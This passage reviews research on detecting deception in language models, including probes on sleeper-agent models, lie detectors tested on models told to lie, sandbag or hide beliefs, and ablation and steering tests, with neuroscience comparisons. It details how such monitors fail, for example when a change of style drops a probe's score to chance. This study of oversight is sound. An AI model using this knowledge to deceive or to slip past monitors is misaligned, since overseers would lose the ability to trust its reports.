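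Two further results make the evidence more convincing than a comparison of two variants. The same method found no separation in Claude 2 before the sleeper-agent training, so the difference between "2023" and "2024" in the prompt was not enough to produce one. The probe also gave low scores to 2024 prompts unrelated to code, which the sleeper agent answers normally. It therefore responded to the combination of year and task that leads to the harmful behaviour. Prompts with the two years were hardly distinguishable in the early layers and differed most for coding questions near the middle of the model.

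It is less clear that the probe found a representation of deception or danger. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached an AUC of up to 0.987, although the questions had no connection to dangerous behaviour. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. The researchers needed the test labels to identify that direction, so it could not have been used as a detector. The two groups of prompts were so far apart that many directions could separate them.

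The Anthropic researchers caution that their training may have made the signal unusually prominent. They taught the model two opposite behaviours and gave it a simple cue for choosing between them, which a model can easily learn by forming a large internal switch. The switch is on in one group and off in the other, so it doesn't cancel out as a constant fingerprint would. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not have such a switch.

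### One model with instructions to lie

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, used an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, without special training. They trained their probe on the pairs of prompts described earlier, which tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. They then tested the probe on the model's own replies, in which the model played characters with a reason to lie, concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test (sandbagging). The probe's AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999.

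Others have reproduced the ranking. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.963 on the role-playing dialogues for a probe on layer 22 of 80.

It is less certain how many lies the probe would catch in practice. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless replies. Cooney and colleagues found that the published code set this threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a reply by its average score. With the threshold set from averages, the probe caught 73.2%. In the reproduction on role-playing dialogues, the detection rate was 86.7%.

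A fingerprint can't explain the high AUC, but the replies also differ in content, so a probe might detect lies from the text alone. For example, *AgentDecept* (2026) took records of Gemini models working as agents, including some in which the model falsified information, and ran the text through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. A probe on GLM's activations identified the records containing falsified information with an AUC of 0.979.

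GLM had not written this text and had no intention to deceive anyone, so its activations could contain information about Gemini's deception only to the extent that the text revealed it. A probe like this may still be a useful monitor, but its success doesn't show that the deceiving model has a detectable state of its own. Despite that AUC, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsified records at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

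A probe can also flag content as deceptive when nobody is being deceived. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in research on misaligned AI, applied the probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues to falsehoods that nobody was meant to believe, including sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, an actor rehearsing a deceptive line and a translator translating one. The probes often had high false-positive rates on these examples.

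Researchers can design tests that remove some of these differences. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) includes a test in which true and false answers follow the same prompt, which tells the model to play a character who gets facts wrong, so the prompt can't reveal the label. But the researchers supply the answers, so the model is processing falsehoods that it did not generate.

### How much depends on the prompt

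Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompt pairs, factual statements, layers and choices of tokens. For Gemma-2-9B, the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, the topic and structure of the statements 2.5%, and the layer 2.7%. They tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, so the result for the layer doesn't cover early layers.

They conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive, not the content of the statements. The small effect of the statements suggests that the probes don't depend on a particular topic. But a new prompt changes both the requested intent and the wording of the request, so the large effect of the prompt could come from either.

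They compared the default pair, the one that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used, with alternatives on ten datasets:

| Probe | Average AUC on ten datasets | AUC on one dataset of lies under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt pair | 0.689 | 0.374 |
| One prompt pair for all datasets, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 | not given |
| Best prompt pair for each dataset, chosen from its test results | 0.797 | 0.697 |

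The last row overestimates performance on new data, because the choice relied on the test labels. Probes trained directly on a dataset did far better, with an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The models' activations therefore contained enough information to separate the groups, but the probe trained on prompt pairs didn't detect it.

The score of 0.374 means the default probe tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one example from this dataset, the prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation. When asked whether Boeing knew about software problems before two fatal crashes, the model answers truthfully, and the probe flags the reply as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may score honest replies as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained on prompts about outright lies classified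 this example correctly.

They also wrote prompt pairs for 16 specific types of deception, such as bluffing and forgery, and tested every probe on artificial data for each type. The matching probe was among the top three in 8 of the 16 cases. Ranking 16 probes at random would put the matching one in the top three in about three cases, so matching the prompt to the type of lie seems to help, though not reliably.

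### Pirates and Shakespeare

A change of style can be enough to make a probe fail. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion weights. The training data were the models' answers to factual questions, with one prompt asking for honesty and another for falsehoods. The probes reached an AUC of at least 0.998 on plain text. Kumar then changed the style in eight ways, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English, slang and sarcasm.

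| Model | Original probe, eight new styles | Probe also trained on four of the styles, tested on the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.759 | 0.979 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.485 | 0.983 |

The larger model's original probe did no better than guessing in the new styles. But a probe trained on four of those styles worked almost perfectly on four others, so the activations must still have contained a usable signal. The original probe failed because its narrow training data let it rely on features that were informative only in plain text.

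The improved probe is robust to style, but what it detects may simply be the instruction to lie. As Kumar acknowledges, between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were in fact correct, because the models did not always lie when told to. Suppose a probe ranked all the actual lies above every honest answer but could not distinguish these correct answers from honest ones. Even at the lower figure of 29%, its AUC would be only

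0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.855

The probes reached 0.998 on plain text, so they must also have given high scores to correct answers that followed an instruction to lie. Some of these answers may have been attempted lies by a model that had the fact wrong. The others were honest answers that the probes wrongly flagged.

### Other kinds of lies

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test detectors on a wider range of lies. It contains honest and deceptive replies in six scenarios, some from models told to lie and some from models trained to lie. According to a summary by Cooney and colleagues, linear probes and a detector based on answer probabilities performed close to chance in many of the settings.

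The results vary greatly between scenarios. Natarajan and colleagues' default probe had an AUC of 0.984 on the benchmark's "convincing game", in which the model has explicit instructions to lie.

Some of the failures may be due to the labels. One set of models in *Liars' Bench* learned to do badly on yes-or-no questions whenever the prompt contained a certain kind of phrase. Cooney and colleagues point out that this could be a reflex that doesn't involve contradicting a belief, in which case we shouldn't expect a lie detector to respond.

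Tests by Cooney and colleagues help to separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of the type of lie. The probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did badly on models fine-tuned to hide a belief about the user's gender. When Cooney and colleagues instead prompted the original models to hide the belief, the probe's accuracy was still near chance, so it was evidently unsuited to this kind of lie. A second probe, which reads the activation when a model answers the question "did you lie?", was right 85% of the time on the prompted models and did worse only after fine-tuning.

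The probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues was one of the detectors whose accuracy dropped to near chance across the trained models, but its AUC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. It could still rank many of the lies above honest answers. Much of its accuracy loss came from its threshold, which was set on ordinary chat replies and no longer fell between the scores for lies and those for honest answers.

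Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, examined a probe that transferred poorly. They trained it on role-playing dialogues in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on three other datasets. The AUC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of the insider-trading scenario and 0.606 on sandbagging.

They then broke the activations down into principal components, the directions along which the role-playing activations vary most. Using only 8 to 15 of these components, a probe trained on the same role-playing data reached 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset and 0.832 on sandbagging. The role-playing data therefore contained a signal that transfers, but the ordinary probe gave more weight to other components, which appear to represent surface features of the role-playing dialogues. Yoo and Skapars picked the 8 to 15 components using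 labelled examples from the new datasets, so this isn't a method for detecting unknown kinds of lies.

Detectors more flexible than linear probes have the same problem. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic, collected lies that models told of their own accord or under pressure in 12 settings. The lies included false statements on behalf of an employer, denials of an ability and made-up explanations for an answer. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models with LoRA to read a conversation and answer whether it contained a lie.

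Training on half of the types of lie raised the AUC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, the AUC was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning. Neither longer training nor combining more datasets closed the gap.

Most of the successful transfers were between lies that looked alike. A detector trained on models falsely denying that they could draw pictures with text characters also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose. Both settings involve a claim of inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues report that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lies did.

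They also had trouble deciding what counted as a lie. GPT-5, a stronger model, reviewed the candidate lies with access to the correct answers and changed about a quarter of the labels. Some of the poor transfer may therefore be due to inconsistent labels, or to behaviours that people would all call lying but that have little in common inside the model.

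## What neuroscience learned about decoding and use

Even a probe that recognized every kind of lie would show only that the activations contain information about lying, not that the model uses that information. Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem since they began training classifiers on brain scans.

### How researchers decode brain activity

*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes a simple decoding experiment with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of nearby neural activity. A person in a scanner looks at stripes tilted at one of two angles. The scanner measures one number for each small block of the brain, called a voxel. The researchers pick a region, such as the primary visual cortex (V1), where the cortex begins to process what the eyes see. Each viewing then gives them a list of numbers, one per voxel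 in that region, much like an activation in a language model.

They train a linear classifier on some of the viewings and test it on the others. If it predicts the tilt better than chance, the region's activity contains information about tilt.

Older methods averaged all the voxels in a region, which can hide information carried by differences between voxels. Suppose a region has two voxels, and an image tilted one way produces the activity (3, 1) while an image tilted the other way produces (1, 3). The average is 2 in both cases, but a classifier that subtracts the second number from the first can tell them apart. Using patterns instead of averages, Haxby and colleagues found information about faces even when they excluded the brain area that earlier work had identified as specialized for faces.

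### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein criticize an inference that they call the decoder's dictum: if a classifier can decode something from a pattern of activity, that is strong evidence of what the pattern represents. By a representation they mean an internal state that carries information and has a function in the system because of that information. They reconstruct the case for the dictum roughly as follows:

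1. If a classifier can tell two conditions apart, the activity contains information about them.
2. If the brain encodes something in a pattern of activity, there must be a way to decode it.
3. A pattern represents something if it carries information about it in a format that the rest of the brain can use.
4. A linear classifier adds up weighted inputs, roughly as a neuron does, so the brain can use whatever such a classifier can read.
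5. Successful linear decoding is therefore good evidence of a representation.

The fourth step is the weak one. Researchers already distrust nonlinear classifiers, which can extract information that the brain could not. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too, meaning that they use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

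The tilt experiment is an example. V1 does represent orientation, and classifiers can decode it from fMRI, but nobody is sure why this works. Cells that prefer the same orientation sit together in narrow columns, and a typical voxel is too coarse to pick them out. There are at least three competing explanations:

- Each voxel happens to contain slightly more cells for some orientations than for others, and the classifier adds up these small imbalances.
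- V1's map of the visual field has larger-scale biases towards certain orientations.
- The classifier detects activity caused by the edges of the striped pattern.

In the first explanation, many tiny differences add up to a clear signal, as they do in a fine-tuning fingerprint. So even here, where the dictum gives the right answer, the classifier may not be using the same signal as the brain.

Comparing only decoding accuracies would lead a researcher to mistake V1 for the brain's main motion area. Most cells in the middle temporal area (MT, also called V5) respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the cells in V1 are sensitive to motion at all. Yet Seymour and colleagues decoded motion from fMRI with 86% accuracy in V1 and 65% in MT. A later study found a direction-related bias in the fMRI response in V1 but not in MT, which may explain the difference.

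### Three objections and a proposal

Ritchie and colleagues cite six examples from individual studies and reviews to show that careful scientists do believe the dictum. One is a review that defines information as "explicitly represented" if a linear combination of neurons' activity can read it out. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models*, a 2018 paper from within the field, also concedes that researchers sometimes move too quickly from information to representation.

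The motion results count against trusting only the regions where decoding works best, since decoding was more accurate in the less specialized area. Poor decoding is also an unreliable sign that a region lacks the information. Dubois and colleagues studied face-processing areas in monkeys and could not decode a face's identity from fMRI in some areas where single-neuron recordings showed that it was strongly represented.

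The third objection is that decoding is good evidence if it also predicts behaviour. Williams and colleagues had people distinguish shapes, and could decode the type of shape from both early visual areas and a later area, the lateral occipital complex. When people answered wrongly, the information disappeared only from the later area, which suggests that only the information there guided their answers.

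Ritchie and colleagues accept this as useful evidence but don't think it is enough. A region can carry information that merely correlates with the information the brain uses. Activity in V1, for example, predicts whether a person is seeing a certain visual illusion, but that may be because V1 influences later areas that determine what the person sees.

Ritchie and colleagues propose comparing the structure of brain activity with behaviour in more detail, using a psychological model of how people make the judgement. In one study, Sha and colleagues asked people how similar various animals and objects were, and looked for brain regions where more similar items also produced more similar activity. In other studies, Carlson and Ritchie found that people responded faster when the activity was farther from the classifier's decision boundary, as a standard model of perception predicts. Ritchie and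 colleagues consider these results a step in the right direction, but not enough to establish what the activity represents.

A similar test of a deception probe would compare the probe's score on each answer with the behaviour of a single fine-tuned variant. If the probe detects something connected to dishonesty, its score might rise with the probability the variant assigns to the wrong answer. A constant fingerprint could not produce this relationship, although clues in the wording of the questions still could.

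Transfer tests can mislead brain researchers too. *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* applied one to V1, checking whether a classifier trained to read a pattern's position at one orientation still worked at another. It did, which would suggest that V1 encodes position independently of orientation. That conclusion is known to be wrong, because V1 cells respond to particular combinations of position and orientation. The error can arise because each voxel pools many cells. If a voxel contains cells for every orientation at one position, its total activity reveals that position at any orientation.

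Some neuroscientists now routinely distinguish between information that can be decoded from the brain and information the brain uses. *Neural representation of phonological wordform in temporal cortex*, a study of how the brain stores the sounds of words, separates latent information from a functional representation, which must also influence later processing.

### The retina and the first layers

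*Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* (Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that closely resembles a probe on an early layer. The retina has information about everything a person sees, so a powerful enough decoder could use its activity to classify images, for instance as cats or dogs. This would not show that the retina's main purpose is to classify images.

Later brain areas change the format of the information from the retina so that a simple readout can use it, but they can't add new information about the image. Similarly, once a language model's weights are fixed, the embeddings of all the tokens, in order, determine everything the model computes from a text. A decoder that contained a copy of the model could therefore start from layer 0 and recover any judgement the model reaches at layer 20.

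This supports the argument from depth, but Zolfaghari's probes were linear, and a linear decoder would be poor at using the retina's activity to tell cats from dogs. The example fits better if a person looks at all the cats through blue-tinted glasses and all the dogs through clear ones. A linear decoder could then sort the retina's activity almost perfectly, just by detecting the tint. A fingerprint likewise gives a simple decoder an easy signal that matches the labels.

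### Silencing an area that tracks decisions

Researchers can test whether the brain uses a signal by switching off the neurons that carry it. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, did this in two rhesus monkeys. The monkeys watched a patch of moving stripes for about a second and reported its overall direction by looking at one of two targets.

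Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) seemed to track the decision as it formed. Their activity ramped up or down during the trial, and did so faster when the motion was stronger. Katz and colleagues also measured each neuron's choice probability, which is an AUC for how well the neuron predicts the monkey's choice when the stimulus is identical on every trial. Because the stimulus doesn't change, a neuron can't score well just by responding to the motion on the screen.

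The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily stops neurons from firing, into either LIP or MT. They measured the monkeys' sensitivity, which is how strongly the animals' choices depended on the motion.

| Area | Average AUC for the monkey's choice | Sessions with the area silenced | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT | 0.54 | 6 | −68.5% |
| LIP | 0.70 | 21 | −3.7% (not statistically significant) |

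The monkeys apparently did not need LIP to make the choice, even though it was the area that better predicted it. The drug did work in LIP, as electrodes confirmed that nearby neurons had gone silent. In a second task, in which the monkeys could look at either of two targets for a reward, the drug also made them choose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often.

In *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions*, Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen (2018) found the same kind of bias. Silencing LIP reduced choices of the opposite side by 23–36% when monkeys chose with their eyes and by 11–12% when they chose with a hand. LIP therefore matters for some decisions, whatever its role in judging motion.

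Katz and colleagues considered whether other brain areas might have taken over for LIP, but found no sign of a change within or across sessions. They also ran six sessions with both targets on the side that the silenced LIP normally handles, to limit help from the other half of the brain. The monkeys' performance still didn't clearly change. The team left open the possibility that LIP contributes to the decision alongside other areas that can make it without LIP.

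### The reply: other areas can compensate

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues repeated the test with four monkeys and did find an effect. They first mapped the part of LIP with the relevant neurons, then silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

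In the first hundred trials after the injection, all four monkeys chose the side opposite the silenced area less often than before. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they chose correctly about 60% of the time when the correct target was on that side and 80–100% of the time when it was on the other side.

The bias faded almost completely over 500 trials, even though the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from session to session. Other parts of the brain had presumably learned to compensate, although the experiment did not show which ones.

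This could explain the earlier null result. The median session in Katz and colleagues' experiment had 409 trials, so an effect limited to the first part of a session would have been diluted. Jeurissen and colleagues also suspect that the smaller injections left many of the relevant neurons active, which would have made the effect weaker and compensation faster. The highly visible motion in the earlier task may also have contributed, because it gave the monkeys less reason to gather evidence over time, which LIP is thought to help with.

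Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that a part of the brain can have a causal role without being necessary. If removing a signal has no effect, the signal may be unused, or something else may have replaced it. But their results still don't support the decoder's dictum. Silencing LIP mainly caused a temporary bias, with no consistent loss of sensitivity. Silencing MT had a large effect on sensitivity, although its neurons barely predicted the choice.

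### Decision signals that survive silencing

Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, found that a single area can contain several signals that predict a choice for different reasons. They reanalysed electrode recordings from MT in two monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots, and from V4, another visual area, in two monkeys that judged shapes.

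The recordings included local field potentials, which are voltage fluctuations produced by the combined activity of many cells. These fluctuations partly reflect the input that an area receives, so they continue when muscimol stops the area's neurons from firing. If the fluctuations still predict the choice while those neurons are silenced, the prediction can't depend on the neurons passing the signal on.

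Silencing either area made the monkeys worse at their task, so both areas contribute to these decisions. Hou and colleagues then compared how well the fluctuations predicted choices before and after the drug, using stimuli of matched difficulty:

| Frequency of the fluctuations | AUC for the choice, before | AUC for the choice, after |
|---|---|---|
| 70–150 Hz | 0.521 | 0.501 |
| 30–70 Hz | 0.526 | 0.521 |

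Before the drug, both signals predicted the choice about equally well, and only the silencing revealed a difference. The faster signal disappeared, which is consistent with a causal role but doesn't prove one, because fast fluctuations closely follow local firing and should weaken without it. The 30–70 Hz signal survived, so it probably came from elsewhere, perhaps as feedback from areas involved in the decision.

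Signals below 30 Hz differed between monkeys and partly reflected whether the previous trial had earned a reward. The previous trial's outcome is an ordinary confound, since an unrewarded trial might change both the monkey's brain activity and its next choice.

All three signals began to predict the choice roughly 100 to 116 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, with no reliable difference between them, so their sources could not be identified from timing. Similarly, the layer where a probe works best does not identify the source of the signal it detects.

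Hou and colleagues also trained a linear decoder to identify the stimulus from the fast fluctuations. Its accuracy in V4 was 62.6% before silencing and 61.6% after, so V4 still held information about the stimulus that it could no longer send anywhere. In MT, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 51.9%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the MT decoder was only slightly better than chance before silencing.

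### Lie detection with brain scans

Brain researchers have also built deception classifiers. Farah (2014) counted at least three attempts since 2010 to have fMRI-based lie detection admitted as evidence in US courts.

In *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a classifier really detects deception. They scanned people playing a game with two ways to split some money. Option A might give the player $10 and a partner $7, while option B reversed the amounts. The player sent the partner a message to influence their choice, and the partner then chose an option without seeing the amounts.

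In the deception task, the player had to say which option would earn the partner more money, so recommending the selfish option meant lying. In the control task, the player could only say "I prefer that you choose option A" or the same about B, which could be selfish but not false.

The researchers trained a classifier on the deception task and tested it on people it had not seen. For each person, they averaged brain activity separately over the lies and over the truthful messages, and the classifier labelled 78.8% of these averages correctly. But it could not tell deceptive choices from merely selfish ones. On the control task, it distinguished selfish choices from generous ones 69.7% of the time, and this accuracy was not statistically significantly different from its accuracy on the deception task.

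The cause is the kind of aliasing Jayabahu describes. In the deception task, every lie was a selfish choice and every true message was a generous one, so the classifier could learn to detect lying or selfishness.

The high accuracy also depended on averaging. For single decisions, the AUC was only 0.566 in the deception task and 0.554 in the control task, so the decoder would be of very little help to a court trying to determine whether a particular statement was a lie.

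Lee and colleagues then tried to remove the confound. Let b be the classifier's list of weights, with one number per voxel, and let C be a list that describes how each voxel's activity varies with selfishness in the control task. The corrected weights are

b − λ × (C·b / C·C) × C

where λ controls how much to subtract. In a toy brain with two voxels, take b = (3, 1), C = (1, 1) and λ = 1. Then C·b = 4 and C·C = 2, so the correction subtracts 2 × (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1). If selfishness raises both voxels equally, it no longer changes the score.

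The corrected classifier had an AUC of 0.560 for deception, almost as high as before, and its scores were no longer related to selfishness in the control task. It could also distinguish lies from merely selfish choices, though with an AUC of only 0.533. Three other methods could not, including one that added the control task to the training data and labelled all of its messages as truthful.

Before the correction, activity at the back of the brain, where visual processing begins, predicted deception well. Afterwards it no longer did, while parts of the frontal cortex that earlier studies had linked to deception still predicted it. An early visual area is an unlikely place to find deception, just as layer 1 of a language model is, but the researchers needed the control task to show that the visual area's signal came from something else.

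Even the corrected classifier may not be specific to deception. For example, only the deception task required players to consider whether a message was true, so the classifier might detect that extra effort.

### Where the comparison with language models holds

The statistical problem is the same for brains and models, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies neuroscience's warnings about decoding to probes.

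The mismatch between decoding and use also occurs in artificial networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the parts of the activations corresponding to the objects, but replacing those parts did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes found little information about the count there.

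The case for the dictum assumes that a system can read what a decoder reads from it, which is more plausible for language models than for brains. Neurons don't take fMRI signals as input, but a language model's layers do multiply activations by weights, much as a linear probe does. If a probe can read something from the activation at one token, a later layer could in principle read it too. This argument applies less directly to Zolfaghari's probes, which used an average over the whole text. No single position in the model holds that average, although attention can compute something similar.

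The two-variant design has no close counterpart in these brain studies. Each person in the experiment by Lee and colleagues both lied and told the truth, so the classifier could not succeed by recognizing individuals. Comparing an honest and a dishonest variant of a model is like scanning one person who always lies and another who never does. A classifier could separate those scans by the shape of the two brains. The design is tempting with models because researchers can start with two identical copies, but fine-tuning makes the copies different, so a classifier could likewise succeed by recognizing which copy it was given.

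Models are also far easier to experiment on. Researchers can record every activation exactly, change an activation along a single direction, and rerun the same text with everything else unchanged. An injection of muscimol silences a region about 5 millimetres across, which stops everything the neurons there were doing, not just the function being studied. In their LIP experiments, Katz and colleagues also had to compare behaviour across sessions that were typically a day apart. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes how researchers can use ablation in a language model to remove the information a probe detects and see whether the behaviour changes.

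A model with fixed weights can't learn to compensate over hundreds of trials, as the monkeys did, but it may already have a backup. Hochman and colleagues found that a second, deeper set of layers could usually do the processing needed to recall a fact. If a model gives the same answer when researchers disrupt one layer, a later layer may have done that layer's work within the same run.

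## Removing or adding the probe's direction

Researchers can test whether a language model uses what a probe detects by changing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's answers change. Ablation removes the part of each activation that lies along the direction, and steering adds to that part.

### Two ways to change an activation

A probe's weights, w, point in some direction in the space of activations. Dividing w by its length gives a direction u of length 1, and h·u is then how far an activation h extends along it. Ablation by projection subtracts that part:

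h′ = h − (h·u)u

Steering adds a fixed amount, α:

h′ = h + αu

Take a toy probe with w = (3, 4). The length of w is 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). For the activation h = (3, 1), h·u is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Ablation gives

(3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08)

and steering with α = 2 gives

(3, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 2.6)

Ablation sets the activation's component along u to zero, so the probe gives every text the same score, b. Steering instead raises the component from 2.6 to 4.6. In both cases, the model continues its computation from the new activation.

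Projecting out u can remove more than the difference between two groups. If activations measure about 10 along u for honest texts and about 12 for dishonest ones, projection sets both to 0, a value neither group normally has. Setting both to 11 would remove the difference and keep the model closer to its usual state. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, do this for single neurons by setting the neuron to the midpoint of its values on a true and a false version of the same statement.

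### Information that a model doesn't need

Two studies from 2020 showed why such tests are necessary. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still identify the tense of new sentences from the representations of a model trained on this data, with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the tense information came from the word embeddings, which the models had inherited from earlier training. For a similar model that started with random embeddings, the probe's accuracy was only 61.4%.

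*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed information about a property from BERT, a 2018 language model, and measured how well the model still predicted words. One projection is rarely enough to remove a property, because other directions may carry the same information. The researchers therefore trained a linear classifier, projected out the directions it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until a new classifier did barely better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

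| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Whether a word starts a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could read phrase boundaries well (always guessing the more common answer would give 59% accuracy), but removing them did not harm BERT's word predictions. That result applies only to the last layer and to words BERT could see. When the researchers hid the word BERT had to predict, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Earlier layers may also have already used the phrase boundaries.

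### A truth probe taken apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues asked which parts of a truth probe's direction affect a model's answers. They tested the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B in the setting from Long and colleagues, where a prompt tells the model to judge statements incorrectly. At layer 20 of 42, their probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

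They broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed collection:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each direction d belongs to one feature, and f measures how active that feature is. For any one text, most of the f values are zero. The collection here had 16,384 features.

The researchers ranked the features by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and then by how much a tiny change in each feature would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, so the rankings are related, but most of the features closest to the probe were not among those with the most influence on the answer.

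The researchers removed a feature by subtracting its f × d from the activation. Removing 16 features from the top of both rankings flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2% and the probe-only features flipped 8.5%, a smaller gap.

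The shared features had an advantage because the researchers had selected them partly for their influence on the answer, but that influence doesn't fully explain their effect. In a comparison with 16 features per group, removing the features selected for influence alone flipped 5.4% of answers, while removing the shared ones flipped 12.1%. The size of the change doesn't explain the effect either. The shared features made up only 5.7% of the activation's length, compared with 13.9% for the 16 features closest to the probe, yet removing the shared ones flipped about twice as many answers.

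Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model uses something along that direction, but it may not be honesty. On 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the model did not become more honest.

The imbalance arises partly because the model had initially answered "True" 710 times and "False" 90 times. Even so, 12% of the "True" answers flipped, compared with 4% of the "False" ones. The shared features seem to push the model towards saying "True", regardless of the facts.

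This method works only if the autoencoder preserves what the probe detects. Tiwari and colleagues also tried it on a probe that detects when Qwen3-8B cheats by writing code that passes only the tests it can see. The autoencoder preserved 26% of that probe's signal. Removing 50 features changed 32.7% of the probe's classifications on the autoencoder's version of the activations, but only 2.1% on the real activations.

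### Steering the honest variant

Zolfaghari used steering to test the direction that separates the honest and dishonest variants. The direction ran from the average honest activation to the average dishonest one, at the layer where each model's probe did best. Zolfaghari scaled it by a factor α and added it to the honest variant's activations while that variant answered TruthfulQA questions. If the direction causes wrong answers, a positive α should produce more of them and a negative α fewer.

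An α of 1 meant a push as long as the average activation at that layer. A program labelled each answer as correct or incorrect according to which of two reference answers it resembled more. The table gives the share of incorrect answers, with 60 answers in each cell:

| Model | α = −2 | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
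| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Across these models and three runs of Gemma-2-2B, the share of incorrect answers was between 0.017 and 0.250 higher at α = 2 than at α = −2. With 60 answers, chance alone typically moves a share near one half by about 0.065. Only Llama's difference of 0.250 is clearly larger than that, and Llama's results don't fit the prediction. A push of −1 should have made its answers more honest, but the share of incorrect ones rose from 0.53 to 0.78. The share didn't rise steadily with α in any model.

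Zolfaghari also read five sample answers per condition and found that pushes of 1 or more in either direction often made the models repeat a word or short string dozens of times. This was worst in Llama. The program still has to match such text to one of the two reference answers, but the match isn't evidence of whether the model was honest.

The pushes were probably much too strong. Llama's average activation at layer 1 had a length of 30.8. Zolfaghari also reports a "signal norm" of 0.05 for that layer, which appears to be the distance between the two variants' averages. If so, even the weakest push was about 600 times as large as the natural difference between the variants. (The perfect AUC at layer 1 would then rest on a gap of less than 0.2% of the activation's length.)

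The experiment therefore can't show whether the direction affects honesty, and Zolfaghari draws no causal conclusion. A much smaller push might change the answers while leaving the text intact, or it might do nothing. The steered adapters may also have had a different configuration from those in the main experiment, as in the paraphrase test.

### What each outcome could mean

Even a clean experiment would leave several explanations open.

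| Outcome | Possible explanation | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
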